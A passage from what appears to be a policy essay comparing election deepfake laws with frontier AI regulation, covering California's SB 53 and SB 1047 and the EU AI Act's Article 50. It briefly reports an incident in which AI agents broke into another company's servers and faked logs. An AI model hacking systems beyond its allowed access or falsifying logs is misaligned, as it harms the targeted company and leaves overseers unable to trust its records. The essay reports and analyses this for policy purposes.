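Nobody died in the hack. The provision on deception comes closest to covering it, because the agents faked logs and a cybersecurity test is not obviously designed to provoke deception. But someone would still have to show that the risk of catastrophe had materially increased, and the company that decides whether to file a report has little reason to conclude that it had.

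The law's yearly review won't fix this because it covers the definitions of frontier models and their developers, but not the definition of an incident. Newsom's office told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs", which is true of the computing threshold but not of the incident definition that failed. Legislators can amend the rest of the law at any time, but an ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect on January 1, 2028, about a year and a half after the hack.

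The incident did change some minds. OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that by mid-September, Newsom had signed new AI bills on independent audits and other subjects.

### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

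The European Union worked more slowly. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 to give companies one set of AI rules across the EU, and negotiators reached agreement in December 2023. They wanted to finish before the European Parliament election of June 2024, but they did not write the labelling duties in Article 50 for that election. Those duties were due to start on August 2, 2026.

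Under Article 50, companies that provide AI systems must tell people when they are dealing with one, unless this is obvious. They must also mark synthetic output so that software can detect it. Organisations that publish a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. For clearly satirical or artistic work, the disclosure must not spoil the audience's experience. This avoids the problem California had with labels that fill the screen.

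The Act's definition of a deepfake includes objects, places and events as well as people, so it could cover altered ballot-counting footage, which most American laws do not. But the Act does not bind people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so a voter could post the same footage without a label.

In 2026, the EU revised the Act's timetable through a package called the AI Omnibus. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) confirms that Article 50 took effect on August 2 as planned, while the rules for high-risk systems moved to December 2, 2027. The one exception to the Article 50 date was that providers whose systems were already on the market had until December 2, 2026 to start marking their output, according to Usercentrics, a privacy software company. Breaches of Article 50 can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according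 to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation.

The Omnibus itself became law in a hurry. It came into force on July 27, six days before the high-risk rules would have started. Legislators had set that start date years earlier, and it had become a deadline for changing the law. After negotiators reached a provisional deal in May, Simmons & Simmons' *Provisional agreement reached on AI Omnibus package to amend EU AI Act* warned that it was still unclear whether the extra time for marking covered all AI systems or only existing ones.

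Companies also had to follow guidance outside the statute. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that the Commission's guidelines on Article 50 are much more detailed than the Act and can narrow exceptions that look available in its text. The Commission can revise these guidelines faster than the EU can amend the Act, but only the courts can give a binding interpretation.

#### Did slower drafting age better?

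Article 50 has aged better than the American deepfake laws in one respect. The Commission proposed its duty to identify AI systems 19 months before ChatGPT appeared, yet the duty applies to a chatbot that argues with voters. It may not help much, though. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, users knew they were talking to a chatbot but didn't know its instructions.

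The Act's stronger measure against this problem is to class systems intended to influence how people vote as high-risk. That brings duties on risk management, documentation and human oversight. The Omnibus postponed these duties, among other rules, so even a law written slowly enough to anticipate a danger can fail to apply when the danger arises.

SB 53 had more expert preparation than most deepfake bills, but an incident still exposed a gap in it within a year of its signing. The EU's chatbot rule lasted longer mainly because its drafters described a situation, a person dealing with a machine, rather than what the machine could do. Drafters working under a deadline could also have written such a rule.

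### Acting early or waiting

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench policies that don't work if they act too soon, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait.

SB 1047 is the strongest example in favor of acting early. In 2024, eight members of Congress from California urged Newsom to reject the bill and called the concerns behind it "hypothetical". He vetoed it, and the Hugging Face attack came less than two years later. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that the bill would have advanced state AI policy by about two years. A government needs time to hire staff, agree on audit methods and learn what to ask companies, so an early law can be useful even if legislators later rewrite most of it.

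It is less certain that SB 1047 would have prevented or exposed the hack. Wiener believes it would have covered the incident, but he wrote the bill and was running for Congress when he said so. Two of the members of Congress who opposed it, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, said they had no regrets, and Khanna still thinks AI regulation belongs at the federal level.

The argument for waiting is that early mistakes spread. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes how New York and Illinois have followed California with their own frontier AI laws. When several states copy a definition that turns out to be wrong, each has to correct it separately. A badly written law can also lose in court and give challengers a precedent to use against better laws.

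Waiting helps only if somebody collects evidence in the meantime. Texas and California had deepfake laws for five years before the surge of 2024, but nobody seems to have used them, so other states learned little from them. SB 53 is supposed to produce evidence by requiring companies to publish their safety plans and report incidents. Because the threshold is so high, the state's first summary of incidents, due from January 2027, may contain little. In August, the Assembly member who chairs the privacy committee said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. Singer and colleagues still listed better incident reporting among California's unfinished tasks in November.

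The case for acting early is much stronger for reporting and testing requirements than for bans on what people may post, because a mistaken ban does more harm and is harder to undo. An unnecessary reporting duty wastes some of a large company's time, and legislators can repeal it. But if a ban on speech is too broad, it silences people during a campaign, and the election can't be rerun.

### How far the comparison with frontier AI goes

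Election deepfake laws were unusually hard to defend in American courts because they restrict political speech, which the First Amendment protects more strongly than almost anything else. A rule that requires a company to secure its model weights or test for dangerous abilities mainly regulates conduct, and courts usually uphold such rules if the government has a rational reason for them. The failure of AB 2839 is therefore weak evidence that a hurried law on AI security would fail in court.

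Disclosure is a partial exception. SB 53 makes developers publish documents about how they manage catastrophic risk, and a developer could argue that this is compelled speech. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and handle content such as hate speech and misinformation. California would reply that safety tests produce facts about a product, and courts let governments require factual, uncontroversial disclosures about products. The reply is convincing for test results but less so for a company's opinion of how likely a catastrophe is.

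State rules on AI developers also raise legal questions that hardly arise for deepfake laws. A company could argue that California is regulating business in other states. But in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, even though most of the farms were elsewhere. Inspectors who want to enter a laboratory may need a warrant. Developers could also claim that forced disclosure destroys the value of their trade secrets.

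The two fields also differ in practical ways. A deepfake law can apply to anyone with a phone, while SB 53's main duties apply to a handful of companies that can afford lawyers and compliance staff. Voters can see a deepfake, but outsiders may never learn what a model did inside a company's systems unless the company reports it. OpenAI itself disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and it let in outside investigators, who agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked.

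Legislators working on frontier AI also have no fixed date to plan around. They could count back from November 3, 2026 to know when a deepfake law had to be in force, but nobody could have told them in 2025 that a reporting rule had to be ready by the following June. They also can't rely on courts to find every mistake quickly. Christopher Kohls had a strong motive to challenge AB 2839 and got most of it blocked in 15 days. No company has a reason to sue over a reporting law that requires too little of it, so the gap in SB 53 went unnoticed until agents had broken into another company's servers.
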